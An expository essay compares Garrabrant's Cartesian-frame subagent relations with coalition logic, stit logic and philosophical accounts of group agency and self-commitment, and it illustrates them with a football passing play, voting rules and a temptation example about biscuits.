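The left back, considered by himself, can take the ball or leave it, and if he leaves it, the right back carries it. His table is therefore the same as the team's, and the right back's table is too, by the same reasoning. Each back and the team are subagents of each other, and each back can ensure that he is the carrier.

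But they cannot both do so on the same play. If we try to form the tensor, one of the four pairs of options has both backs taking the ball. The left back's choice ensures that the left back carries it, and the right back's choice ensures that the left back does not. No world can satisfy both, so the tensor has four options and no environment states. It also has no sub-tensors, because nothing remains from which to recover the backs' frames. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* proves that this happens whenever one agent can ensure a set of worlds and the other can ensure that the world falls outside it. Garrabrant concludes that the tensor makes sense only for agents that do not overlap. For example, an agent that controls anything cannot form a team with itself, since it would have to make two incompatible choices at once. The two backs also overlap, because both of their tables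 contain the same decision about who carries the ball.

There are several ways to describe the play without double-counting the choice of ball carrier, and the right one depends on who makes that choice. If the left back decides and the right back takes the remaining role, the left back has two options and the right back has one. The partition construction gives this result, because grouping the team's options by carrier leaves one joint choice in each block, so the right back has nothing to select. If the passer chooses which back to hand the ball to, neither back makes the decision.

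If both backs really do act independently, we have to describe what they can try to do:

| left back | right back reaches for the ball | right back holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **reaches for the ball** | nobody carries it | left back carries it |
| **holds back** | right back carries it | nobody carries it |

Here all four combinations are possible, and there is a new outcome, in which nobody carries the ball. The left back can no longer ensure that he carries it. By reaching for it, he can ensure only that either he carries it or nobody does. Together, the backs can still ensure that a particular one of them carries it, by choosing the corresponding combination. In this version, the backs may fail to achieve "exactly one carries the ball", which previously limited what they could choose.

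### Results, options and menus

A group can limit its members in several ways. In the passing play, the receiver affects the *result* of the passer's choice. The passer can throw left wherever the receiver runs, but his throw alone doesn't determine whether the pass will be complete. The receiver's influence adds columns to the passer's table and weakens what he can ensure, without removing any of his options.

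With the two backs, a teammate's choice removes an *option*, because the left back can't take the ball once the right back has it. A Cartesian frame can't show this directly, because its rule must assign a world to every option in every environment state. The modeller can replace the option with an attempt, as in the last table, or give the decision to one player, but either change produces a table with a different division of power.

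The group can also determine a player's options before the play begins. *On a Hierarchically Decomposed Agent*, an informal manuscript on collective behaviour, models a composite agent as presenting "fields of action" to its components, while a larger structure presents one to the composite agent. A coach offers the players a set of plays in this way, and the league's rules limit what the coach can offer.

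The effect of a menu depends on whether it applies to the players separately or together. Suppose the coach forbids throws to the right. The passer can then only throw left, which lets the receiver ensure {T, B} by running left and {I} by running right. The team has lost two of its four joint choices but can still ensure both sets.

Suppose instead that the coach lets the players choose either side, as long as the throw and the run go to the same one. This rule also removes two of the four joint choices, but it puts the passer and the receiver in the same position as the two backs. Each nominally has two options, but they can't choose independently because each one's choice determines the other's. If they choose at the same moment without a signal, they may break the rule, so the coach has to call a side or put one of them in charge.

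## What a group can bring about that its members cannot

Logicians and game theorists compared the powers of groups and their members long before Garrabrant. Two of their theories apply directly to the passing play. Coalition logic describes what each possible group of players can ensure. Stit logic, named for the phrase "seeing to it that", describes what a player or group brings about by a particular choice. Both use the earlier tables' strict standard for ensuring a result, and both rule out players like the two backs, who cannot choose independently.

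### Effectivity functions

An *effectivity function* assigns to each group of players, or *coalition*, all the sets of worlds that it can ensure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) traces the idea to work by Moulin and Peleg in 1982 on voting in committees. Let C be a coalition, and let o be the rule that gives the outcome once every player has acted. A set of worlds X belongs to E(C) if

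there is a joint strategy s for C such that o(s, t) lies in X for every joint strategy t of the other players.

This is the same as ensuring X in a frame whose rows are C's joint strategies. The passing play has three players and therefore eight coalitions, counting the empty one:

| coalition | smallest sets it can ensure |
|---|---|
| **nobody** | {I, T, B} |
| **any one player** | {I, T, B} |
| **passer and receiver** | {I} and {T, B} |
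| **passer and defender** | {I, T} and {I, B} |
| **receiver and defender** | {I, T} and {I, B} |
| **all three** | {I}, {T} and {B} |

A passer who conspires with the defender can prevent a touchdown. If he throws left and the defender covers left, the result is B when the receiver runs left and I when the receiver runs right. The effectivity function treats the passer and defender as a coalition like any other, because it contains no information about who plays for which team.

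### Superadditivity

A list of what each player can do in isolation doesn't tell us what happens when they all act at once. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, therefore attaches a whole game to each state of the world. In his coalition logic, the formula [C]φ means that coalition C can ensure that φ is true. The main principle about how coalitions combine is *superadditivity*. If C and D have no members in common, then

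[C]φ ∧ [D]ψ → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ).

If C can ensure φ and D can ensure ψ, then together they can ensure both, because each coalition's strategy works whatever the other does. The coalitions must not overlap, because the two strategies might require a shared member to do different things at once. For example, the passer and the receiver together can ensure {I} and can ensure {T, B}, but they cannot ensure both at once, because no world lies in both sets.

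A coalition never loses power by gaining members. *Beyond Ability* (2026) derives this from superadditivity. The new members can at least ensure the set of all worlds, so if C can ensure X, the larger coalition can too. This corresponds to the earlier rule about what subagents can ensure. The principle compares two coalitions in the same game, so in robot football it compares the team with and without a given robot, with that robot on the field in both cases. Putting another robot on the field creates a different game, in which the team may no longer be able to win if, for example, the new robot is broken and blocks the opponents' goal.

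Superadditivity gives only a lower bound on what a coalition can do. The passer and the receiver can each ensure only {I, T, B} alone, so the principle gives only {I, T, B} for the pair, although together they can ensure either {I} or {T, B}. No other rule could calculate a pair's power from what each member can ensure alone, because the receiver and the defender can ensure the same outcomes alone, but the passer can ensure an incomplete pass with the receiver and not with the defender.

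The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main example, the voting rules of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1973, has the same feature. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes. No country could pass or block one alone, but the three largest could pass one together. Luxembourg's vote never mattered on these proposals, because the other countries' votes always added up to an even number. For other proposals, the twelve votes had to come from at least four countries, so Luxembourg could make the difference by joining the three largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia wrongly treats every coalition with fewer than twelve votes as powerless. France and Germany together could block any proposal, since the other four countries had only nine votes.

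With finer worlds, the members' powers do determine the pair's. Suppose again that each world records the throw, the run and the cover. The passer can ensure the four worlds in which he throws left, and the receiver can ensure the four in which he runs left. Together, these choices ensure the intersection of the two sets, which contains the two worlds in which both happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a general result by Ågotnes and Alechina that covers this case. If every combination of strategies has its own outcome, the smallest sets that a coalition can ensure are the intersections of the smallest sets that its members can ensure. The tensor of the passer and the receiver likewise gave the right team only when the worlds recorded all three choices.

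Coalition logic has four other principles: no coalition can ensure the impossible, every coalition can ensure that some world results, a coalition that can ensure φ can ensure anything that follows from φ, and all the players together can ensure anything the game leaves possible. If there are finitely many worlds, these principles and superadditivity describe exactly the effectivity functions that come from games. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds a further condition for infinitely many worlds.

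The principles exclude the two backs as originally described, because by superadditivity the pair could ensure both of their incompatible results at once.

### Seeing to it that

Coalition logic covers only what a group could ensure. Stit logic, which Belnap, Perloff, Xu and Horty developed, also covers what the group did on a particular play. Its models are trees of moments that branch towards the future, and a *history* is one complete path through the tree. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) describes how an agent's choices at a moment divide the histories passing through that moment into non-overlapping sets. By choosing, the agent restricts the future to one of these sets. The agent *sees to it that* φ if φ is true in every history in the chosen set.

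In the passing play, the worlds I, T and B are too coarse to serve as histories. Either throw can lead to any of the three, so the two throws would not give separate sets. We need eight histories, one for each combination of throw, run and cover. "Throw left" and "run left" are then different sets of four histories each.

The choice of a group is the intersection of its members' choices, as *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) explains. If the passer throws left and the receiver runs left, their joint choice contains two histories, which differ only in the defender's cover. Suppose that the defender covers right and the team scores. The groups' choices then leave the following results open:

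| group | results still possible, given its choice |
|---|---|
| **passer** | I, T, B |
| **receiver** | I, T, B |
| **passer and receiver** | T, B |
| **passer and defender** | I, T |
| **receiver and defender** | I, T |
| **all three** | T |

The passer and the receiver together see to it that the throw and the run match, which neither does alone. But they do not see to it that the team scores, because the defender could have covered left. In stit logic, a group sees to a result only if its choice guarantees that result, so a team gets no credit for a success that depends on an opponent's mistake. Only the three players together see to it that the team scores, which sounds wrong as a description of a touchdown because the defender was trying to prevent it.

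Adding the spectator to the passer and the receiver makes a group of three that also sees to it that the throw and the run match, because intersecting their choices with the spectator's can only remove histories. In *In the realm of agents*, Belnap and Perloff distinguish this plain joint agency from *strict* joint agency, in which every participant is essential. The passer and the receiver meet the strict standard for the match, but the group of three does not, so the standard excludes the spectator, whom the subagent definition included. It still doesn't tell us who belongs to the team, because it also excludes a player who does nothing useful on this play.

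### Are simultaneous choices independent?

Stit logicians assume that any combination of choices by different agents at the same moment is possible. In set terms, if we take one choice for each agent, the chosen sets have at least one history in common. Xu's axiom, which *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) discusses, puts this as a formula. For the passer P and the receiver R it reads

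◇[P]φ ∧ ◇[R]ψ → ◇([P]φ ∧ [R]ψ).

Here ◇ means "it is possible at this moment that", and [P]φ means that the passer sees to it that φ. So if the passer could see to one thing and the receiver could see to another, they could do so on the same play. The pair would then see to both, which is the stit version of superadditivity.

The axiom also rules out some things people commonly say about teams. Belnap and Perloff discuss the claim that one agent sees to it that another agent sees to something, which is impossible in the technical sense of "sees to it". Suppose the receiver can run left or right. If some choice by the passer guaranteed that the receiver chose to run left, that choice would have no history in common with the receiver's choice to run right, contrary to the axiom. Belnap and Perloff use forced choices, obligations and probabilities to describe cases in which one person seems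 to get another to act. For example, a coach who calls "left" may give the receiver an obligation to run left, or make it more likely that he will.

In *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, Broersen and Meyer (2014) call independence the central axiom of stit theory. They say it can be taken to express freedom of choice, since one agent's choice cannot impair another's capacity to choose at the same time. They distinguish freedom of choice from freedom of will and freedom of action, which helps with the two backs. Each is free to reach for the ball whatever the other does, but whether he can carry it depends on the other. The axiom therefore holds if we describe their choices as attempts.

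The independence axiom applies only to simultaneous choices. If the left back takes the ball first and the right back can then no longer take it, the axiom isn't violated. For a team, the axiom is therefore more useful for working out how to describe the players' choices than for learning about the players. If two supposedly simultaneous choices cannot occur together, at least one of them includes something that isn't up to the player alone.

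The coach's rule that the throw and the run must match doesn't violate the axiom either, because the players can break the rule. But the rule is hard to split into separate duties for the two players. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) presents a logic of obligation in which no choice can contain both ideal and non-ideal outcomes. "Throw left" would contain both, since the receiver might run either way, so in this logic matching cannot be a duty of the passer alone.

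### The selection problem

The team can ensure {T, B} in two ways, with the throw and the run both going left or both going right. Suppose the players have no plan and cannot signal. Then neither has a reason to choose left over right, and if each tosses a coin, they match only half the time. They have the same problem if they want an incomplete pass, because there are also two ways to mismatch. So the team has joint options that its members cannot reliably choose, and all its power beyond the passer's depends on these options.

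In *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, Hawke describes two generals who will defeat an enemy if they attack at the same time, but who cannot communicate and have not agreed on a time. Hawke concludes that they cannot enforce victory, although they might win by luck. Coalition logic would count them as able to win, because it requires only that some combination of their actions would succeed. He therefore argues that coalition logic tacitly assumes that the members of a coalition can communicate reliably.

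Hawke introduces a second kind of ability for players who cannot communicate. He assumes they share their goals, understand the game, and avoid any action that guarantees failure. A pair has this ability if one player can succeed alone, or has an action that succeeds as long as the other avoids actions that guarantee failure.

This leads to a surprising result in the passing play. Suppose the defender has already moved to the right and both teammates have seen him:

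| | run left | run right |
|---|---|---|
| **throw left** | T | I |
| **throw right** | I | B |

If the goal is a touchdown, throwing right or running right guarantees failure, so both players go left and the team scores. If the goal is only for the throw and the run to match, no action guarantees failure, and the players again have two good combinations to choose between. So by Hawke's rule they can ensure {T} but not {T, B}, even though every touchdown is a match. This could not happen in coalition logic, where a coalition that can ensure a set can also ensure every larger set that includes it.

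Hawke also finds that players cannot always combine their abilities in this sense, although superadditivity would require that they could. His logic covers only two players, and he notes that extending it to more is not straightforward. He leaves aside the possibility that the players settle on one side because it stands out to both of them.

### What the players know

Other logicians study players who are uncertain about the state of the game. They usually require strategies to be *uniform*, so a player who cannot tell two states apart must do the same thing in both. In *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023), a coalition's strategy is a list of uniform strategies, one for each member.

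Suppose the defender always picks a side before the play starts, he has picked the right, and neither teammate can see him. "Both left" would produce a touchdown, but it would fail if he had picked the left. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of ability. A coalition has *objective* ability if some strategy succeeds from the actual state, and *subjective* ability if some strategy succeeds from every state the coalition considers possible. The passer and the receiver have the objective ability to score but not the subjective one.

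If only the receiver can see the defender, he can adjust his run, but the passer has to throw to the same side wherever the defender is. Whichever side he picks, the defender might be there, so the pair still cannot guarantee a touchdown. In *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (2015), by contrast, the members of a coalition share what they know before they act. The receiver tells the passer where the defender is, and they can guarantee a touchdown by running and throwing to the open side.

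Uniform strategies do not solve the selection problem, because a player can know his own part of a joint strategy without knowing his teammate's. *Representing Strategies* (2016) makes the same point about coalitions in general, where each member must know his own part but no member has to be able to identify the whole joint strategy. "Both left" and "both right" are uniform strategies for the team, and each player can carry out his part of either, but neither player can tell from this which one to follow.

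In *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014), a central planner chooses the joint strategy and all the players know it, so the problem doesn't arise. This is a reasonable model of a football team that has agreed on a play, but it is less suitable when the play breaks down and the passer and the receiver have to improvise.

### When a teammate is unwilling

Now suppose the receiver is angry with the passer and refuses to cooperate. Philosophers who discuss the obligations of loose groups have asked whether such people can still do something together. On one definition, two people have a joint ability to produce a result if each can do his part, the two parts can occur together and would produce the result, and the people could in principle combine them intentionally. The pair can meet all these conditions even when the receiver is angry, since he is able to run left and merely doesn't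 want to. So the pair can still match the throw and the run, although the passer cannot ensure the match by himself.

This joint ability comes in degrees. The receiver's refusal makes a match less likely, and if a match is very unlikely, the pair's ability may be too weak to support an obligation to match. So we can say that the players were able to match without saying that they ought to have.

We can describe the passer's own position more exactly with the conditional powers that the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Goranko and Ju. Given that the receiver runs left, the passer can ensure a match by throwing left. If the receiver may run either way, there are two readings of "the passer can ensure a match":

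- **Weak reading:** for each run, there is a throw that matches it.
- **Strong reading:** there is a single throw that matches every run.

Of the two readings, only the weak one is true. But if the receiver is unwilling and sees the throw before he runs, even the weak reading is false, because he can always run the other way.

### Groups drawn from a fixed list

For any coalition in a game, we can write a Cartesian frame whose rows are the coalition's joint strategies and whose columns are everyone else's. If C is part of a larger coalition D, we get C's frame from D's by externalizing the choices of D's other members, so C is a multiplicative subagent of D. Likewise, in stit logic, the larger group's choice is contained in the smaller group's.

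An effectivity function contains less information than these frames. Two agents may ensure the same sets without being equally powerful, as in the case of the passer with a fixed receiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more detailed notion from van Benthem and colleagues, *basic power*, which is the exact set of worlds that remain possible after a joint strategy. The passer and the receiver have the basic powers {I} and {T, B}, but not {I, T}, which they ensure only because it contains {I}.

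A larger difference is that coalition logic and stit logic start from a fixed list of players. A group is any selection from that list, whether teammates or opponents. Cartesian frames need no such list, because we can compare any two tables over the same worlds. For example, the driver who gives up the country road is a subagent of her earlier self, but the two are not a smaller and a larger coalition, because the list contains only one driver.

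Coalition logic can represent her decision as a change to the game. Ågotnes and Galimullin, whose work is also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, have added operators that give a player new actions or take actions away. The driver is then the same player in two models, one for before her decision and one for after, and she has fewer options in the second.

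## Is belonging to a group the same relation as binding oneself?

In Garrabrant's theory, the driver who gives up the country road and the passer who plays for a team are both subagents. Coalition logic treats the two cases differently, but when Garrabrant introduced his definition in 2020, he claimed that we should think of the two relations primarily as one concept. Three considerations support him:

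- One short definition covers both the player and the committed agent.
- Each case is a natural way to restrict an agent. The player settles only part of each joint choice, and the committed agent has given up some choices altogether.
- Every subagent relation splits into a commitment and a membership, so there is no third kind left over.

Garrabrant offered the first of these as partial support when he made the claim. The other two draw on results he published later in the same series.

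### Committing

Suppose that the team rules out throwing right. Its table loses two rows:

| team that only throws left | defender covers left | defender covers right |
|---|---|---|
| **throw left, run left** | B | T |
| **throw left, run right** | I | I |

The agent of C is an *additive subagent* of the agent of D, written C ◁+ D, if there are sets X, Y and Z, with X contained in Y, and a rule f from pairs (y, z) to worlds such that

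C ≃ (X, Z) and D ≃ (Y, Z),

where f supplies the worlds in both frames. Here Y contains the team's four joint choices, X contains the two with a throw to the left, and Z contains the defender's two covers. Garrabrant and colleagues call the relation additive because adding the missing options restores the original agent.

An agent can also commit to a result, meaning a set of worlds S, by keeping only the rows whose entries all lie in S. If the team commits to {T, B}, it keeps "both left" and "both right", which is the coach's rule that the throw and the run must match. The team cannot commit to scoring, {T}, in this sense, because no row consists only of T and the new table would have no rows.

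The two kinds of subagent differ in what remains when we remove the subagent. Removing the passer from the team leaves the receiver, a teammate who plays at the same time as the passer. Removing the team that only throws left leaves a team that only throws right. Garrabrant calls the receiver a "sister" of the passer and the right-throwing team a "brother" of the left-throwing one. The brother is a version of the team that made the opposite commitment, and the two versions never play together.

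### One morphism or several

The formal difference is that the covering definition allows a different morphism for each environment state, while the additive definition requires one morphism for all of them. For C to be an additive subagent of D, there must be a morphism (g, h) from C to D such that, for every state e of C, there is a state f of D for which h(f) and e have identical columns. The states h(f) and e need not be the same, so a duplicate column in C makes no difference.

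The team that only throws left needs just one morphism, which sends each remaining joint choice to itself and leaves the defender's cover unchanged. The passer needs one morphism for each run. The passer's inner game likewise has a column for each thing the receiver might do, while a committed agent's has only one column, which lists the options it has kept.

Suppose again that the receiver always runs left. The passer's inner game then has only one column, so he is an additive subagent of the team. His table is also identical to that of a team that has ruled out running right, even if the worlds record all three choices. So a player whose teammates all have fixed jobs is formally the same as a whole team that has bound itself. This is good evidence for Garrabrant's view that the two cases are closely related, since we can turn a membership into a commitment by removing the teammates' choices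 one at a time. But a passer with a predictable receiver has not bound himself to anything, and his table doesn't show this.

### The first decomposition theorem

Many subagent relations are neither purely additive nor purely multiplicative, the kind in which an agent makes part of a joint choice. Garrabrant's first decomposition theorem covers these mixed cases. For any frames C₀ and C₁,

C₀ ◁ C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ such that C₀ ◁× C₂ ◁+ C₁.

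Garrabrant illustrates it with a group of children deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. The undecided group is C₁. If it chooses football, it becomes a football team, C₂, which is an additive subagent of C₁. Alice the football player, C₀, is a multiplicative subagent of the football team. Alice the baseball player would need a different frame, because she would have different options and a different environment.

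To follow the proof, suppose the group consists only of Alice and Bob, and each has two possible moves in each sport. The undecided group has eight options, four for football and four for baseball. Alice the football player is a subagent of this group, so some inner game reproduces her table. The table's rows are her two football moves, its columns are Bob's two, and its cells contain the four football options.

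In the proof, C₂ is C₁ without the options that never appear in the inner game. C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁ because only rows were deleted. The inner game still reproduces Alice's table, since the deleted options never appeared in it, and it now contains every option of C₂, which is the test for a multiplicative subagent. Conversely, if C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂ and C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁, then C₀ is a subagent of C₁, because both relations are subagent relations and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent.

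Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that the theorem can clarify any subagent relation by putting it in more familiar terms. How much it clarifies depends on the case. When the worlds are only I, T and B, the defender counts as a subagent of the team he is playing against. His inner game leaves out "throw right, run left", so by the proof he is a member of a team that has committed to avoiding that choice. But that choice has the same row as the other mismatch, so the commitment makes no difference, and the defender is simply a multiplicative subagent of the opposing team. The theorem guarantees that the intermediate frame exists, but not that anyone has made a commitment or joined a team. Garrabrant notes that the split may be less natural in other cases than in the children's.

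A second theorem splits morphisms in a similar way. There is a morphism from one frame to another exactly when we can get from the first to the second, up to equivalence, by deleting columns and then adding rows. For the passer's run-left morphism, we delete the columns in which the receiver runs right, then add rows for the joint choices in which he runs right. The frame in between is the passer with the receiver fixed to run left.

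### What a short definition can show

The general definition is short once we have morphisms and the frame ⊥, whose agent picks the world, but the additive and multiplicative relations also have short definitions in the same terms. The additive definition uses a single morphism for every state. The multiplicative definition requires that C is a subagent of D and that, when the rows and columns of both frames are swapped, D is a subagent of C. If brevity shows that there is one general concept, it also shows that there are two more specific ones, and we can't tell from brevity which is primary.

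The decomposition theorem has the same limitation. In a city laid out on a grid, we can split every trip into a north–south leg and an east–west leg. This makes "trip" a useful general notion, but it doesn't make north and east the same direction.

A better reason to use the general concept is that some results hold for both cases and need only one proof. For example, the earlier rule about what subagents can ensure applies both to the passer and to the team that only throws left. We can therefore often treat membership and commitment together when we ask about power, but to decide who belongs to whom we usually need their differences, such as whether the rest of the team exists or is only an alternative.

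### The alternative from category theory

A reader who commented on Garrabrant's original post asked how his definition compares with the standard notion of a *subobject*. In many branches of mathematics, this is how one makes precise the idea that one structure sits inside another: the subobjects of a set are its subsets, and the subobjects of a group are its subgroups. A subobject of D is given by a *monomorphism* into D, which for Cartesian frames is a morphism (g, h) that meets two conditions:

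- g sends different options of C to different options of D.
- h reaches every environment state of C.

The commenter described the resulting agent as one that has some of the larger agent's options and may be unable to distinguish some of its environments. The commenter saw the precommitted agent as a special case in which the environments stay the same.

However, that special case covers the whole notion up to equivalence. If h sends two states of D to the same state of C, the equation for morphisms implies that both states lead to the same world for every option the smaller agent has kept. For example, if the driver gives up the seaside road and keeps the highway and the country road, her journey is worth 5 or 6 whatever the weather, so we can merge rain, cloud and sun into one state. She can't tell the three apart only because they no longer make any difference to her. Every subobject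 is therefore an additive subagent, and every additive subagent is equivalent to a subobject.

The proposal therefore includes commitments but excludes ordinary team members such as the passer, because a single backward map cannot reach all of the passer's states. It excludes the spectator and the defender for the same reason, although Garrabrant's definition counts them as subagents. The proposal also has a technical disadvantage. Garrabrant wants equivalent frames to count as subagents of each other, but the team's four-row table is not a subobject of the same table with its duplicate row deleted, because g would have to send four options to three without repeating any.

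The commenter accepted that Garrabrant chose his definition to express what he wanted. Subobjects don't help if we want "subagent" to include football players, but they show that a well-established notion, with a definition as short as Garrabrant's, separates the two cases he wants to unite.

### When others respond to a commitment

In the definition of an additive subagent, the two frames share the same environment set Z. But people often bind themselves precisely to change what others do. Suppose that the team announces that it will only throw left, and that the defender believes this and always covers left. The table now has a single column:

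| team after the announcement | defender covers left |
|---|---|
| **throw left, run left** | B |
| **throw left, run right** | I |

The team that has made the announcement can ensure {B}, which the original team could not. A subagent cannot gain power in this way, so the team that has made the announcement is not a subagent of its earlier self.

A broken-up pass is of no use to the team, but some commitments of this kind are valuable. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. If one of them visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, she has fewer options than before, but she can ensure more because the other driver may now have to swerve.

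To represent such a commitment, the modeller can make the announcement one of the original team's options and build the defender's reaction into the rule. In the next table, the columns give the defender's cover when he hears no announcement. If he hears one, he covers left:

| original team | covers left without an announcement | covers right without an announcement |
|---|---|---|
| **announce, then both left** | B | B |
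| **announce, then mismatch** | I | I |
| **no announcement, both left** | B | T |
| **no announcement, mismatch** | I | I |
| **no announcement, both right** | T | B |

If we keep only the top two rows, the columns become duplicates, leaving the table of the team after its announcement. That team is now an additive subagent of the original. But the original team can now also ensure {B} by making the announcement and then sending both players left. The theory can therefore describe a commitment that influences others, as long as we count the power that comes from making it as the earlier agent's. If we describe the earlier team only by the plays it can run, we leave this power out.

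### The person as a team over time

Accounts also differ on who the committed agent is. In 2020, Garrabrant described a person who makes a precommitment as effectively replacing herself with a weaker agent. In 2021, Garrabrant and colleagues described the same case as one agent across time. The mathematics is the same either way, but the comparison with a team changes. A player and a team are two agents that exist at the same time, whereas in the later description the driver is related to herself.

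Decision theorists often model a person who makes a series of choices as a series of *timeslices*, each of which is the person at a particular time and makes its own decision. The philosopher Natalie Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, stresses that this is only a way of modelling people and does not imply that they really consist of temporal parts. Her main example is a person who wants to eat just one biscuit at teatime, but knows that after the first she will want a second. Call the timeslice that decides whether to take the first biscuit T1, the one that decides about the second T2, and the one that looks back afterwards T3. Between them, T1 and T2 settle the outcome:

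| | T2 would stop | T2 would take a second |
|---|---|---|
| **T1 takes none** | no biscuits | no biscuits |
| **T1 takes one** | one biscuit | two biscuits |

Timeslices T1 and T3 rank one biscuit first, none second and two last. T2 ranks two first, one second and none last. T1 can predict that T2 will take a second biscuit, so T1 does best to take none. This result is perverse because all three prefer one biscuit to none.

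An earlier timeslice, T0, can help by giving away all the biscuits but one. The person as a whole then loses the option of eating two biscuits, so in terms of Cartesian frames, the person afterwards is an additive subagent of the person before. But T1 gains power, because the right-hand column disappears from T1's table and T1 can now ensure that she eats exactly one biscuit.

T0 could also bet a colleague that she will eat only one, or announce it in the common room so that she would lose face by eating more. Neither measure deletes a row from the earlier table. The bet changes "two biscuits" to "two biscuits and a lost bet", which may not be among the worlds in that table. Gold adds that even giving the biscuits away arguably only makes a second one harder to get, since T2 could go to the shops. Few real commitments delete an option completely, so the additive relation is usually an idealisation.

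In standard decision theory, T0 cannot simply decide to stop at one and rely on T2 to carry out the decision. Gold proposes treating the person as a team over time whose members are her timeslices, an idea that goes back to an earlier chapter, *Team reasoning, framing, and self-control*. T2 can then ask what the person over time should do, and do her part in it. An intention is a plan that one timeslice makes and later ones remember. Gold compares the timeslice that makes the plan to a football coach who tells the players what to do.

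This example contains both of Garrabrant's relations, and they hold between different things. Each timeslice is a component of the person over time, just as the passer is a component of the team. The person without the spare biscuits is a restricted version of the person who had them. Gold contrasts two ways of resisting temptation: T0 can restrict T2's options, or T2 can act as a member of the team while the second biscuit is still on the table. So philosophers who treat successive selves as a team apply membership to a new case, which does not commit them to saying that membership and self-binding are the same relation.

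### How far the comparison goes

A person's timeslices can fail to work together for the same reasons as teammates. Gold (2018), in *Putting willpower into decision theory*, considers Jo, who has two days to prepare for an examination. Each day of study lowers her utility by 3 units and later raises it by 5. Suppose that each timeslice cares about the others but counts its own experience double. The timeslice choosing then does better by resting, whatever Jo does on the other day. It gets 2 rather than 1 if she studies on the other day, and 0 rather than −1 if she rests. Yet both timeslices prefer two days of study, which give each of them 1, to two days of rest, which give each 0.

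In this version, Jo doesn't need to think of herself as a team. A timeslice that simply added up everyone's utility would study whatever the other did, because the benefit of 5 exceeds the cost of 3. Gold therefore changes the example so that Jo passes only if she studies on both days, and passing is worth 10. The totals for the person over time are:

| | studies on day two | rests on day two |
|---|---|---|
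| **studies on day one** | 4 | −3 |
| **rests on day one** | −3 | 0 |

Studying on day one is now worthwhile only if Jo is likely enough to study on day two. If p is the probability that her second timeslice will act as a member of the team, the first should study when 4p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 3/7. The passer has a similar problem, because the value of his throw depends on what the receiver does.

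But timeslices can't make agreements as teammates can. Gold doubts that ideas of reciprocity and social contract apply to one person's successive selves, and she discusses a dilemma posed by Johanna Thoma. If the timeslices belong to the same agent, it is unclear why the latest preferences should not replace the earlier ones. If they are completely separate, any scheme of cooperation is imposed on a timeslice that never agreed to it. Gold replies that timeslices can be separate from each other and still belong to one person. She compares the person to a nation with successive governments, each of which can repeal its predecessor's laws but is supposed to act for the whole nation. This explains how T2 *could* act for the person, though a critic can still ask why she should.

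Gold concedes that means–end reasoning cannot settle whether the timeslice's ends or the person's ends count, because the two differ and such reasoning can't begin until we know whose ends to start from. *Multiplicity self narrative and akrasia* (2014) draws the opposite conclusion from a comparison with families. It defends the view that someone can rationally do what is best for the part of her currently in control, against the interests of the whole person, just as she can rationally put herself before her family.

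Decision theorists also disagree about whether rationality links a person's choices over time. Thoma notes, in discussing the philosopher Andreou, that many think all rational requirements apply at a single time. But Andreou holds that a person who makes a series of choices should not end up with a clearly worse result than she could have had. Gold's account does not depend on Andreou's principle, because T2 can identify with the person over time at the moment she is offered the second biscuit.

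## Does "subagent of" behave like "part of"?

Garrabrant's relation covers people who bind themselves as well as people who join teams, so it is wider than parthood in the everyday sense. It might still follow the same formal rules. Philosophers study these rules in *mereology*, the theory of parts and wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) discusses four that are especially relevant:

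- Reflexivity: everything is part of itself.
- Transitivity: any part of a part of a thing is part of that thing.
- Antisymmetry: no two different things are part of each other.
- Supplementation: if a thing has a proper part, meaning a part other than itself, it also has a part that does not overlap this one. Two things overlap if they have a part in common.

Most theories of parthood include the first three. Supplementation requires that something be left over when we take away a proper part. Most authors accept it too, but it has more opponents. The entry leaves open whether "The goalie is part of the team" describes parthood at all. We can test the subagent relation against the four rules without settling that, as long as we treat equivalent frames as the same agent.

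### Reflexivity and transitivity

Every agent is a subagent of itself, because the morphism that leaves all options and states unchanged reaches every state. This may sound odd, and some philosophers object to the same claim about parts. Biologists, for example, use "part" for the working subunits of an organism, and no organism is a subunit of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that reflexivity merely treats identity as a limiting case of parthood, and that we can still talk about proper parts when we want to exclude it. Similarly, we can think of a team as the limiting case of its own subagents, where nobody is left out and nothing ruled out.

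The subagent relation is also transitive. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with their categorical definition, but their corporation example is easier to follow with the covering definition, which requires that morphisms together reach every state the smaller agent can face. Suppose a personal assistant in the sales department decides whether a quote goes out today or tomorrow. The rest of the department sets the price, the rest of the corporation sets the credit terms, and the customer decides whether to buy.

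| agent | chooses | faces |
|---|---|---|
| **assistant** | day | price, credit terms, customer |
| **sales department** | day and price | credit terms, customer |
| **corporation** | day, price and credit terms | customer |

One state the assistant can face is a high price, long credit and a willing customer. Since the assistant is a subagent of the department, a morphism between them reaches this state from some state of the department, here long credit and a willing customer. Since the department is a subagent of the corporation, another morphism reaches the department's state from some state of the corporation, here a willing customer. The composite of the two morphisms has a forward map that adds the price to the assistant's choice of day and then adds the credit terms. Its backward map takes the willing customer to the assistant's state. The same construction works for every state the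 assistant can face, so the assistant is a subagent of the corporation.

Garrabrant and colleagues add that the assistant is not a subagent of the finance department. We can show this with the earlier rule that a subagent with at least one environment state cannot ensure anything that its superagent cannot. The assistant can ensure that the quote goes out today, and the finance department cannot. This argument works only if the worlds record when the quote goes out, rather than just the year's profit, for example.

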